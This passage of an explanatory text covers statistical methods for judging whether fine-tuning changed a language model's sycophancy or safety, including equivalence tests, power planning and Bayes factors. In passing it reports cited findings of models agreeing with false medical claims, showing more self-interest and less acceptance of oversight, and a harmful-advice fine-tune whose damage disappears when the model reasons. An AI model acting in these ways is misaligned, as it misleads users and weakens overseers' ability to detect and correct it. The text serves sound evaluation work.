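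Sycophancy tests have no fixed options, but asking each model the same prompts twice gives the information needed. For single replies, the expected turnover splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{turnover} = \text{average self-disagreement} + \text{average squared change in the chance of failing}$$

With the 10% self-disagreement assumed earlier, luck accounts for 0.10 of the 0.18, or 100 changes, and training accounts for the other 0.08, or 80 changes. The changes due to luck would split into roughly 50 new successes and 50 new failures. The 80 real changes could come from 60 prompts that switched from certain failure to certain success and 20 that did the opposite, or from smaller shifts on more prompts. In the first case, if a developer read the 70 newly failed replies to find out what training had broken, only 20 would be real losses and the rest would be due to luck.

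The same caution applies to reports of large turnover during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models answered up to 25% of benchmark questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end of training. The models attempted each question at several checkpoints, so some of the earlier correct answers were probably lucky.

Researchers can measure turnover beyond luck directly if they sample enough replies per prompt. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did this for a change in the input instead of the weights. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question, and sampled 20 replies with the extra text and 20 without. They estimated how much apparent change came from sampling by comparing mock "before" and "after" groups drawn from the replies without extra text, then subtracted that estimate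 from the measured change. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, changed by 0.0 points. But accuracy on individual questions moved by an average of 4.3 points in one direction or the other, and it fell by almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

The affected questions also differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero. Fine-tuning may not behave the same way, but if it does, a developer could not use the questions affected in one model to predict those affected in another.

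### What an average can hide

Individual losses matter more when they share a subject. In the invented example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts contain false medical claims, and failures on those rose from 30 to 50 while failures on the other 900 fell from 270 to 210. The total would still be 260, a 4-point improvement overall, even though the model had become much more likely to agree with dangerous medical errors.

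Averaging over behaviours can also hide a change. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of misalignment, and the overall score did not change even though self-interest and acceptance of oversight did. If one of seven behaviours worsens by 14 points and the others do not change, an equally weighted average moves by only 2 points.

The remedy is to name the important groups of prompts beforehand and report each with its own interval. The intervals will be wide, since a group of 100 prompts has about three times the standard error of the full 1,000. Searching through dozens of groups afterwards will usually find an apparent change by chance.

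Thinking about groups also helps in judging how large an average effect could plausibly be. Gelman and colleagues suggest starting with the effect when an intervention works as intended, then allowing for cases where it works less well or not at all. Their default for medicine and social science assumes that half the cases are unaffected and the others get half the ideal effect on average, so they divide the ideal effect by four. A developer who expects fine-tuning to cut the failure rate by 8 percentage points when it works as intended would then plan for an average cut of 2 points. The divisor is a rule of thumb that nobody has calibrated for language models, but the reasoning still applies. Fine-tuning can't improve responses to prompts that the base model already passes reliably, and it may not fix failures that look unlike the training examples.

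### Setting the smallest effect that matters

Whether 4 points is enough depends on how many failures the change would prevent, how bad each one is and what the change costs. A break-even calculation puts these together:

$$m = \frac{C}{V \times H}$$

Here *m* is the smallest effect that matters, as a proportion. *V* is the number of relevant conversations while the model is in use, *H* is the harm from one failure, and *C* is the cost of adopting the fine-tuned model plus any harm from side effects, such as correcting users who were right.

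Suppose the developer in the invented example expects 1.2 million conversations in which a user states something false and invites agreement. If each failure does $2 of harm and adoption costs $48,000, then *m* is 0.02, or a fall of 2 points in the failure rate. If each failure does $20 of harm, *m* is 0.2 points. If the harm is $2 but there are only a tenth as many conversations, *m* is 20 points.

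*H* is usually the least certain number. If reasonable people put the harm anywhere between $0.50 and $8, the threshold ranges from 8 points to half a point. The 4-point result falls within that range, so it can't settle the argument. It may help to separate failures by severity, because praising a bad poem and confirming a wrong drug dose each count as one failure in the test but need very different thresholds.

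Test prompts also tend to be harder than ordinary conversations. If real users see a failure rate of 6% instead of 30%, the improvement can't be expected to stay at 4 points. Cochrane gives an extreme example, in which subtracting 10 points from a 7% risk leaves an impossible risk of −3%. A safer guess is that the relative reduction carries over, though this too needs checking. Removing 13% of failures would then lower the 6% rate by 0.8 points, which is worth $19,200 in the example, well short of the $48,000 cost. To cover that cost, the fine-tuning would have to lower the rate in real use by 2 points. That means removing a third of failures, which on the test would be a fall of 10 points.

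The developer has to set these figures, like any margin, before seeing the results. Hopewell and colleagues similarly ask researchers to state the difference a trial was designed to detect and explain why they chose it.

### Why significant results tend to be too large

If developers report an effect only when it is statistically significant, the reported effects will be too large on average. Suppose the recipe in the invented example truly lowers the failure rate by 2 points, and the standard error is the 2.41 points calculated for one training run. An estimate is significant only if it is more than 1.96 × 2.41 = 4.7 points from zero, so an accurate estimate of 2 points would not be reported. Every significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 2.4 times the true effect, even if the developer made no mistakes in the analysis.

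Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show how to calculate this. The analyst assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the study many times with the same standard error, and keeps only the significant estimates. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of those estimates divided by the true effect, and the Type S error rate is the share of them with the wrong sign. The table shows both for the invented example.

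| True improvement (points) | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Significant results in the wrong direction | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.34 (checkpoint) | 2.6 | 85% | under 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.34 (checkpoint) | 2.6 | 32% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.41 (recipe) | 4.7 | 38% | under 0.1% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.41 (recipe) | 4.7 | 13% | 2% | 3.0 |

Significant estimates exaggerate the true effect only slightly when power is high, but the exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. Wrong signs become common only when power is below about 10%, so for most fine-tunes the size of a significant estimate is more doubtful than its direction.

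Gelman and Carlin describe a far worse case. A psychology study reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 points between phases of the menstrual cycle. The p-value was 0.035, which implies a standard error of about 8.1 points. Because political preferences are stable, Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference is 2 points, the study's power is 6%, and statistically significant estimates are on average 9.7 times the true size and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

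The assumed effect has to come from outside the data, because using the study's own estimate would be circular. Gelman and Carlin also warn against assuming the smallest effect that matters, since the effect a developer needs may be much larger than training can produce. If the developer cared only about effects of at least 5 points and assumed a true effect of 5, significant estimates would appear to exaggerate the recipe's effect by only 35%. If the true effect were 2 points, they would be three times too large.

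Some statisticians dislike the method partly because it requires assuming an effect. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues accept that selecting significant results inflates the estimated effects, but they prefer to report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have reached significance. They would also replace the Type S error rate with a minimum-effect test. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens (2025) also objects that Gelman recommends the calculations but seldom uses them. Gelman replied that he seldom needs them because he doesn't select results by significance, and that he still recommends them to people who do.

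The critical effect size is the better figure for a developer to report every time, because it doesn't require guessing the true effect. If a single-run result is reported with a critical effect size of 4.7 points, readers can tell that any significant estimate of a 2-point effect would have overstated it. The exaggeration ratio is useful when there is a credible outside estimate of the true effect, perhaps from earlier fine-tunes of the same kind.

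Selecting results for their size can inflate estimates even without a significance threshold. In Kaplan's preliminary run, aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points, with an interval from roughly 7 to 30. Kaplan chose that behaviour for further study partly because the fall was large, and therefore expected a somewhat smaller fall in the next test. With newly written questions, the fall was 12 points, although the first interval was so wide that ordinary noise could explain the whole difference. A developer who tries many fine-tunes and announces the best one risks overstating its effect in the same way.

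Reporting only statistically significant estimates exaggerates effects, so the simplest protection is to report every estimate. If the true effect were 2 points, all the estimates from many repetitions would average 2 points. Any single estimate could still be far off, but shrinkage can reduce that error by pulling noisy estimates towards more plausible values.

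## Planning the sample and testing for no meaningful change

The developer in the invented example could have calculated before training that one run would give little evidence about the recipe. This calculation requires only a rough estimate of the standard error, and it shows which effects a planned study would probably detect or miss.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

A two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates will fall short of that line, so power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to lie far enough beyond the line that only a fifth of estimates fall short, which on a bell curve means another 0.84 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

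$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

The 80% power is a convention, and it means the test will miss a real effect of that size one time in five. A developer looking for damage may want to miss fewer. Kaplan notes that the minimum detectable effect is 16% larger at 90% power and 29% larger at 95%.

In the invented example, the standard error for the recipe claim is 2.41 points with one run, so the minimum detectable effect is 6.7 points. With five runs, the minimum detectable effect drops to 4.5 points. It stays above 3.7 points however many runs the developer adds, because extra runs don't reduce the 1.34 points of error in the original comparison of two checkpoints.

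Those figures treat the whole 1.34 points as noise from the choice of prompts, which is the safe assumption if the developer has not asked any prompt twice. With the reply noise assumed earlier, each new run would also bring fresh replies from a fine-tuned model, and the figures would be 4.1 points for five runs and 3.2 points for unlimited runs. Under either assumption, a developer who cares about a 2-point effect of the recipe needs both more prompts and more runs, for instance 10,000 prompts and 13 runs.

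Researchers have often skipped this calculation. In 2020, Card and colleagues showed that many standard test sets in language technology were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed, as Chandrahas recounts. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), these test sets included many in GLUE, a well-known collection of language tasks on which researchers were reporting small gains as new records.

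The minimum detectable effect varied widely within Kaplan's medical-advice experiment. For the 30 self-interest questions, it was about 3 points on Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points on Llama. Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its verdicts varied little. For the 35 harmful requests, which had no alternative wordings, the minimum detectable effect ranged from 11 to 23 points. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change in self-interest on the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions.

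Small changes in rare failures are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power. It needs more if the prompts include several wordings of the same question, because in Kaplan's data the similarity between wordings multiplied the variance by up to three. Some published rates below 1% come from tests with only eight questions, which are too few to detect such small changes however many replies the researchers collect.

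The minimum detectable effect is useful for planning a study but adds little once the results are in. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment on how the wording of review comments affects a coding model. For one model, the estimated effect was 27.6 points and the minimum detectable effect was 34.9. The paper correctly says that the experiment can neither show an effect of that size nor rule it out. It also points out that comparing a tested effect with its minimum detectable effect only restates the p-value. Readers of a finished study learn more from the interval around the estimate.

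### Dividing the budget between prompts, replies and runs

For a claim about one checkpoint, the developer should spend nothing on extra training runs. If each model answers every prompt once, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is roughly

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times \text{share of prompts on which the models disagree}}{\text{effect}^2}$$

If the disagreement rate is 18% of prompts, detecting a 4-point effect takes about 880 prompts, a 2-point effect about 3,500 and a 1-point effect about 14,000. The developer has to guess the disagreement rate or measure it in a small pilot.

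Many sample-size calculators ignore the pairing. The standard formula in Chandrahas's *evalci* software treats the two models' answers as separate samples. To detect a fall from 30% to 26%, it gives a sample size of nearly 2,000 prompts, more than twice as many as the paired comparison needs. The software also offers a simulation that allows for some prompts being hard for both models.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used a formula for separate samples to plan 796 replies per condition, enough to tell a sycophancy rate of 50% from one of 57%. The paper calls this figure approximate because it assumes independent replies, and the study collected at least 1,000 per condition. For a gap of 4 points, the same formula gives about 2,450 replies per condition.

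The most economical number of replies per prompt depends on what prompts and replies cost:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance from replies}}{\text{variance from prompts}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of one more reply from each model}}}$$

In the invented example, the two variances are 0.10 and 0.078. If writing a prompt costs 100 times as much as collecting and scoring a pair of replies, the best number of pairs per prompt is about 11. If the two cost the same, the best number is one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Miller's example, in which more replies per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

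A sample-size formula can mislead if repeated attempts are counted as new prompts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* reports a calculation that 55 pairs of results per model were needed to detect the expected effect on its main score. The study had 36 tasks, so each task was run twice to get 72 pairs. As the paper acknowledges, the study's power still depends on the 36 tasks, and no calculation had set that number.

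When a test has only a few dozen prompts, the number of disagreements limits what it can detect. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, includes a check on whether a model's refusals favour one side of matched pairs of prompts. With nine disagreements, the check has 80% power only if the split is about 91% to 9%. A split of 75% to 25% becomes detectable at about 30 disagreements. Because of these figures, *Qistas* raised the number of pairs from 30 to 50, and it reports any group with fewer than 25 pairs as too small to test. In the invented example, which has 180 disagreements, a split of about 60% to 40% is detectable.

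For a claim about a recipe, training runs are usually the expensive part. If two recipes each vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ and their true averages differ by Δ, the number of runs per recipe for 90% power is

$$R = 2\left(\frac{3.24\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this to their Greek fine-tunes, where σ was 4.4 points. They would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. At the more usual 80% power, they would have needed 8 and 30. They did not have the resources for either. The 95% interval for σ is so wide that the number of runs per recipe needed to detect the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400.

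### Testing for no meaningful change

A study with too little power often produces a result that nobody can interpret. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of language models' stored memories, found a difference of 0.009 in its main score across 172 items, well below the minimum detectable effect of about 0.033. The researchers estimate that detecting a difference that small would have taken 10 to 15 times as many items. They conclude that the result fits "no effect" no better than it fits "an effect too small to detect".

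To claim that nothing important changed, a developer needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as a margin, in one direction or the other. The margin is normally the smallest effect that matters. The usual method is two one-sided tests, which *Hypothesis and equivalence tests*, a chapter in a book on statistical software, sets out in six steps:

1. Define and estimate the quantity of interest.
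2. Choose a significance level, usually 0.05.
3. Set the range of effects that are too small to matter.
4. Test whether the effect is below the bottom of the range.
5. Test whether it is above the top.
6. Take the larger of the two p-values, and claim equivalence only if it is below the significance level.

Suppose that the developer in the invented example had set a margin of 5 points. For the recipe claim, the two test statistics are

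$$z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{-4 + 5}{2.41} \approx 0.4 \qquad z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{-4 - 5}{2.41} \approx -3.7$$

The first test cannot rule out an improvement of 5 points or more (p = 0.34), but the second rules out a deterioration of 5 points or more (p = 0.0001). Equivalence requires ruling out both, so the developer can't claim it, even though the estimate lies inside the margin.

An identical rule is to draw a 90% interval and check whether all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side, which matches two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level. Running two tests doesn't raise the risk of a false claim above 5%, since both have to succeed. (Bayesian analysts can compare a posterior with a similar margin, which they call a region of practical equivalence.)

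The result for the recipe is inconclusive. The 90% interval runs from about −8.0 to 0.0, well past the −5 limit, so the study does not show that the recipe left the failure rate practically unchanged. The usual 95% interval, −8.7 to +0.7, includes zero, so the study does not show a change at the two-sided 5% level either.

A result can pass either test, both or neither. The table applies a margin of 5 points to four invented results.

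| Invented result | 90% interval (points) | Different from zero? | Within 5 points of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint, −4.0 | −6.2 to −1.8 | yes | not shown |
| Original recipe, one run, −4.0 | −8.0 to 0.0 | not shown | not shown |
| Checkpoint, 10,000 prompts, −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 | not shown | yes |
| Checkpoint, 10,000 prompts, −0.9 | −1.6 to −0.2 | yes | yes |

In the last row, the fine-tuning did change the failure rate, but by too little to matter.

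*Hypothesis and equivalence tests* gives a real example similar to the first row. In a study in Malawi, 72.8% of people over 35 collected their HIV test results, compared with 67.9% of those aged 18 to 35. The 4.9-point difference was significant (p = 0.007). With a margin of 5 points, the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.48, because an estimate of 4.9 points is almost as compatible with a true difference just above 5 points as with one just below.

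A developer can also report the smallest margin the result would have passed, so that readers can compare it with their own. Kaplan does this for every result that showed no change. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice was within 2.9 points of the control on the self-interest questions, and a second fine-tune with a different seed was within 4.3 points. For Llama, the comparison between the control and the unmodified model gave a bound of 8.6 points, which is too wide to support a claim of no meaningful change.

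Kaplan's 2.9-point bound is less certain than it looks because the interval leaves out variation between server instances. Kaplan also chose the 5-point reference margin after the measurements, so the bounds are more useful than a verdict of "pass".

### Why two runs per method are rarely enough

Researchers often claim that a new training method performs as well as an old one after finding no significant difference between two or three runs of each. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) worked out how many runs such a claim requires.

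They began with Knopov's own comparison of two ways to train an image model, scored on how well it separates familiar kinds of picture from unfamiliar ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Over two runs each, the methods averaged 0.702 and 0.708. The difference, about 0.006, was within the 0.01 margin, but the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33. The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, almost four times as wide as the allowed range of −0.01 to +0.01.

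To find out whether this was bad luck, Knopov and Shvai used a two-level model:

$$\text{score of a run} = \text{method's average} + \text{the run's own deviation} + \text{noise from the test items}$$

A larger test set reduces only the last term. With *R* runs per method, a standard deviation *s* between the runs' scores and a margin δ, the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about

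$$R \geq \frac{2s^2\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{\delta^2}$$

This assumes that the methods are truly equal. The 1.645 comes from the one-sided tests. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 used in the minimum detectable effect because the test can now fail if the estimate is either too high or too low, so the 20% failure rate is split into 10% for each.

In Knopov's comparison *s* was 0.008, which gives 11 runs per method, or 12 after a correction for small samples. In simulations with the same variation, the two runs per method that the comparison used had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, even if the methods were identical.

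The number of runs needed per method depends heavily on the margin and on the true difference. Doubling the margin to 0.02 reduces the number from twelve to about five, and halving the margin to 0.005 raises it to 45. If the true difference is the 0.0056 that Knopov observed, the original margin of 0.01 requires about 42. Knopov and Shvai call their figure of twelve an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the estimate of *s* from two runs per method is so imprecise that the true requirement could be anywhere from four to several thousand.

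Their remedy is a pilot of four to six runs per method. They tested this with 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. When they took *s* from a five-run pilot and then drew fresh runs, they showed equivalence only 60 to 66% of the time instead of 80%, because most pilots underestimated the variation. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of *s* raised the rate to 78 to 80% but required about 50% more runs.

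Knopov and Shvai also analysed 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with different seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.2 points on one language task and 6.1 points on another. For a margin of 1 point, the first task needs about five runs per method (the fewest for which they trust the formula) and the second needs 636.

Occasional failed runs can also make an equivalence test misleading. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, five runs will include no failure 59% of the time. Those five runs will then agree closely, and the recipe may pass the test even though its average, with failures included, is outside the margin. The low Greek run may have been a failure of this kind.

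### A plan for the invented example

Suppose the developer wants to show that a recipe has no meaningful effect on sycophancy, with a margin of 3 points and an 80% chance of success if the true effect is zero. The standard error has to be at most 3 / 2.93, or 1.025 points. If the models disagree on 18% of prompts, each model answers each prompt once and the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the requirement is

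$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18}{n} + \frac{0.02^2}{R}} \leq 0.01025$$

Many combinations of prompts and runs satisfy this. The table adds invented prices of $2 per new prompt and $1,500 per training run, and omits the cost of replies as negligible.

| Prompts | Runs needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no number is enough | – |
| 2,000 | 27 | $44,500 |
| 3,000 | 9 | $19,500 |
| 4,000 | 7 | $18,500 |
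| 5,000 | 6 | $19,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | $27,500 |

Roughly 4,000 prompts and 7 runs is the cheapest plan. For other prices, the best ratio of prompts to runs is

$$\frac{n}{R} = \sqrt{\frac{0.18}{0.02^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of a run}}{\text{cost of a prompt}}}$$

Here that is about 580 prompts per run. Since replies are easy to collect, the developer could also use 2,000 prompts instead of 4,000 and collect ten replies to each, which gives the same precision if the reply noise is as assumed earlier.

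The plan depends on several assumptions. If the true effect is an improvement of 1 point, which is still well inside the margin, the chance of success falls from 81% to about 62%. If the developer has to estimate the variation between runs from these same runs, it needs eight instead of seven. The prompts also have to be independent, so 4,000 prompts made by wording 800 statements in five ways would not be enough.

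Changing the comparison adds the most runs. The plan compares the recipe with a fixed base model, but to show that the ingredient under test has no meaningful effect, the developer has to compare the recipe with control fine-tunes, which also vary between runs. With 4,000 prompts and the same disagreement rate, that takes 14 runs of each recipe, or 28 in all.

### Showing that safety did not get worse

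A developer who wants to claim that a fine-tune did not make safety worse needs only one of the two one-sided tests, the non-inferiority test described earlier. The fine-tune passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the change in failures is below the margin.

Suppose that in another test the base model complies with 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the fine-tuned model complies with 25. The fine-tuned model newly complies with 15 requests and newly refuses 10. The compliance rate rises by 0.5 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5, so the upper end of the 90% interval is about 1.3 points. The model fails the test with a margin of 1 point (p = 0.16) and passes with a margin of 2 points (p = 0.001).

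The base model complied with only 2% of the requests, so a margin of 2 points allows dangerous compliance to double. Collecting more data would measure the change more precisely, but it wouldn't fix a margin that is too wide. If fine-tuning raised compliance from 2% to 3%, and the models disagreed on 3% of requests, the fine-tuned model would pass about 57% of the time with 1,000 prompts and almost every time with 10,000.

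Small permitted losses can also add up. If a developer compares each release only with the one before it, five releases that each use the full 2-point margin would take compliance from 2% to 12%. Comparing every release with the same original model prevents this. Setting the margin as a fraction of the original failure rate also helps, but it requires more prompts. With a margin of half a point, and the two models disagreeing on 2.5% of requests, the test would need about 6,200 prompts to give a fine-tune that left the compliance rate unchanged an 80% chance of passing.

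A strict margin doesn't help if the test can't detect the harm. Kaplan's Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice got 30 points worse on self-interest with reasoning off, but when it reasoned before answering, it would have passed a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. A developer can check for this problem by running the same test on a deliberately damaged model in every setting that users will have.

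## Giving prior probability to exactly no effect

Equivalence and non-inferiority tests don't give the probability that the fine-tuning had no effect. To calculate that, the developer needs a prior that gives an effect of exactly zero a probability above zero, and most priors don't. A prior that is a smooth curve over effect sizes spreads its probability over infinitely many values, so each single value, including zero, has a probability of zero. No amount of data can change that.

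A spike-and-slab prior solves this by combining a spike, which is the share of prior probability placed on an effect of exactly zero, with a slab, which is the distribution over effect sizes if the effect is not zero. Before seeing the results, the developer therefore has to estimate how likely it is that the training did nothing, and how large the change is likely to be if it did something.

### Two predictions for one estimate

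Suppose the slab is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of *t* points, which is its width. A width of 5 means that the developer expects about two-thirds of real effects to lie within 5 points of zero and 95% within 10. If *d* is the estimated effect and *s* its standard error, the Bayes factor takes three steps:

1. If the true effect is zero, the estimate differs from zero only because of noise. It follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *s*.
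2. If the true effect comes from the slab, the estimate contains both that effect and the noise. Their variances add, so the estimate follows a wider bell curve, with standard deviation √(*s*² + *t*²).
3. The Bayes factor for zero is the height of the first curve at the observed estimate divided by the height of the second.

$$B_0 = \frac{\frac{1}{s}\,e^{-d^2/2s^2}}{\frac{1}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\,e^{-d^2/2(s^2+t^2)}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{t^2}{s^2}}\;\times\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\right)$$

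A value above 1 favours zero, and a value below 1 favours a change.

In the invented example, the recipe claim has an estimate of −4 points and a standard error of 2.41. If the true effect is zero, the chance of an estimate between −4.5 and −3.5 is about 4.2%. If the true effect comes from a slab of width 5, the chance is about 5.5%. The Bayes factor is 0.75, which favours a change by only 1.3 to 1.

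The square root in the formula, 2.3 here, increases the support for the hypothesis of zero because that hypothesis makes a narrower prediction, while the exponential, 0.33 here, reduces it because the estimate was some way from zero.

The square root is also the largest Bayes factor in favour of zero that a study can produce. If the estimate for the recipe had been exactly 0, the exponential would be 1 and the Bayes factor would be 2.3. A developer who began by giving zero a probability of 50% would then raise it to only 70%. With a slab this narrow, a single training run can't strongly support "no effect".

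### From the Bayes factor to a probability

If π is the size of the spike, the probability of an effect of exactly zero after seeing the data is

$$P(\text{zero} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\pi B_0}{\pi B_0 + 1 - \pi}$$

The table applies this to the invented example, using unrounded standard errors.

| Claim and slab | Bayes factor for zero | Probability of zero, 50% spike | Probability of zero, 90% spike |
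|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, width 5 | 0.75 | 43% | 87% |
| Recipe, width 20 | 2.14 | 68% | 95% |
| Recipe, width 5, improvement only | 0.40 | 29% | 78% |
| Checkpoint, width 5 | 0.06 | 6% | 35% |
| Checkpoint, width 20 | 0.17 | 15% | 61% |

Both checkpoint rows are for the result with a p-value of 0.003. A developer who starts with a 50% spike and a narrow slab concludes that the failure rate almost certainly changed, while one who starts with a 90% spike and a wide slab concludes that it probably didn't. They use the same counts and formula, so their conclusions differ only because their priors do.

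The slab that allows only improvement puts all its probability on the side of zero where the estimate lies, which nearly halves the Bayes factor for zero. As with a one-sided test, the developer has to choose it before seeing the data, and it has a similar drawback. If the failure rate had risen by 4 points, this slab would have given a Bayes factor of 5.6 in favour of zero, and the developer would have reported an 85% probability of no effect even though the model had apparently got worse.

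The size of the spike is hard to choose because even a supposedly neutral value depends on how the analyst lists the hypotheses. Software for comparing hypotheses often gives each one the same prior probability. If the list is "no effect" and "some effect", "no effect" gets 50%. If the list is "no effect", "improvement" and "deterioration", it gets a third, and the 43% in the first row of the table falls to 27%.

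*Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (Mulder, 2026) uses data on how people judge discrimination to demonstrate the problem. One analyst compares the hypothesis that two factors have no effect with a single alternative, that at least one of them has some effect, and finds a 97% probability of no effect. Another splits the alternative in two, gives all three hypotheses equal prior probability and gets 86%. With a different standard prior for the effect sizes, the gap widens, with the first analyst getting 81% and the second 47%.

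Mulder recommends setting the probability of zero first and then dividing the rest in whatever proportions the slab implies. The software that Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers (2019) describe in *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* has a default of this kind, with 50% on zero, 25% on improvement and 25% on deterioration, so treating the two directions as separate hypotheses doesn't reduce the probability of zero.

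### The height of the curve at zero

Another route to the same Bayes factor is the Savage-Dickey ratio, named after the statisticians Leonard Savage and James Dickey. The analyst sets the spike aside, updates the slab alone, and compares the height of the curve at zero before and after the data:

$$B_0 = \frac{\text{height of the updated slab at zero}}{\text{height of the original slab at zero}}$$

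This works because Bayes' rule multiplies the slab's height at each effect size by a ratio: the probability of the data given that effect size, divided by the probability of the data under the slab as a whole. At zero, this ratio is the Bayes factor for zero.

For the invented recipe claim, a slab of width 5 has a height at zero of 0.080 before the data and 0.060 afterwards, so the ratio is again 0.75. A slab of width 20 starts much lower, and its height at zero rises from 0.020 to 0.043. It rises because the data have ruled out most of the huge effects the slab allowed for, which leaves more probability for the remaining values, including zero and those near it.

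The ratio is convenient because software that estimates an effect usually produces the updated slab anyway, as thousands of simulated values. It becomes unreliable when hardly any of those values are near zero. This happened in one analysis in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Two ways of estimating the height at zero gave Bayes factors of 30 and 95 against zero, and the paper reported "above 30". A developer with a result that strong doesn't need the exact figure and should not report it to two decimal places.

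### Why a wide slab favours zero

People often choose a wide slab to avoid committing themselves. This does little harm in an ordinary estimate, because a few hundred observations usually overwhelm a vague prior. When the model includes a spike, however, a wide slab amounts to a strong claim about effect sizes. A slab of width 20 predicts that about a third of fine-tunes that have any effect will move the failure rate by more than 20 points. If the estimate is 4 points, the slab has predicted it poorly, so zero looks better by comparison. In the invented example, this slab also puts almost 7% of its probability on falls of more than 30 points, which are impossible because the model fails only 30% of the time.

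If the slab is much wider than the standard error, the square root in the formula is roughly *t*/*s*, so doubling the width roughly doubles the evidence for zero. Costello and colleagues show this with real data from a condition in which they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by about half a point more than in the standard conversation, with a 95% interval from 3.7 points less to 4.9 points more. The Bayes factor for "no difference" was 4.6 with a slab of width 10, 9.1 with a width of 20 and 17.7 with a width of 40. Someone who started at even odds would end up giving "no difference" a probability of 82%, 90% or 95%, depending only on the width.

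Another condition in the same study shows how a Bayes factor could mislead a reader. Asking the AI for shorter replies produced an estimated 2.7 points more change than the standard conversation. With a slab width of 20, the Bayes factor was 4.4 in favour of no difference. Yet an equivalence test could not rule out a difference of 5.4 points (p = 0.13), which is half the effect of the standard conversation. Both results are correct. The Bayes factor compares zero with a slab in which differences of around 20 points are typical, and the data fit zero better. But the data don't show that any difference made by shorter replies is too small to matter. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

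The width has the same influence in tests of AI systems. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The experiment varied the file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start, so it tested the effect of instructions, not of training. One test checked whether a contradictory instruction in a second file made the agent less likely to add a required comment to its code. The agent added the comment 63.7% of the time without the contradiction and 64.1% with it.

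McMillan calculated the Bayes factor for slabs between 0.5 and 5 units wide on the log-odds scale. The evidence for zero grew roughly in proportion to the width, from 4.5 to 43. McMillan concludes that the support for zero is robust because it held at every width tested. But even the narrowest slab corresponds to changes of roughly 11 percentage points. With a slab of about 2 points, which is closer to the effects developers argue over, the formula gives a factor of only about 1.3. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of contradictory instructions, but it does little to rule out a small one.

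### When the slab expects too much

A slab can be centred on a value other than zero. Gronau and colleagues illustrate their software with invented data on 1,000 new employees, half of whom receive training in coping with stress. After six months, 53.8% of the trained employees are still in the job, compared with 49.8% of the others. Despite this 4-point difference, the data raise the probability that the training has no effect from 50% to 76%.

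This is because the slab came from the company selling the training, which had promised a gain of 15 points, with a 95% range from 2.5 to 27.5. A gain of 4 points is much closer to zero than to the promised 15. Gronau and colleagues therefore conclude that the data favour "ineffective" over "highly effective", but note that a more modest effect remains possible. Reporting only the 76% would omit that qualification.

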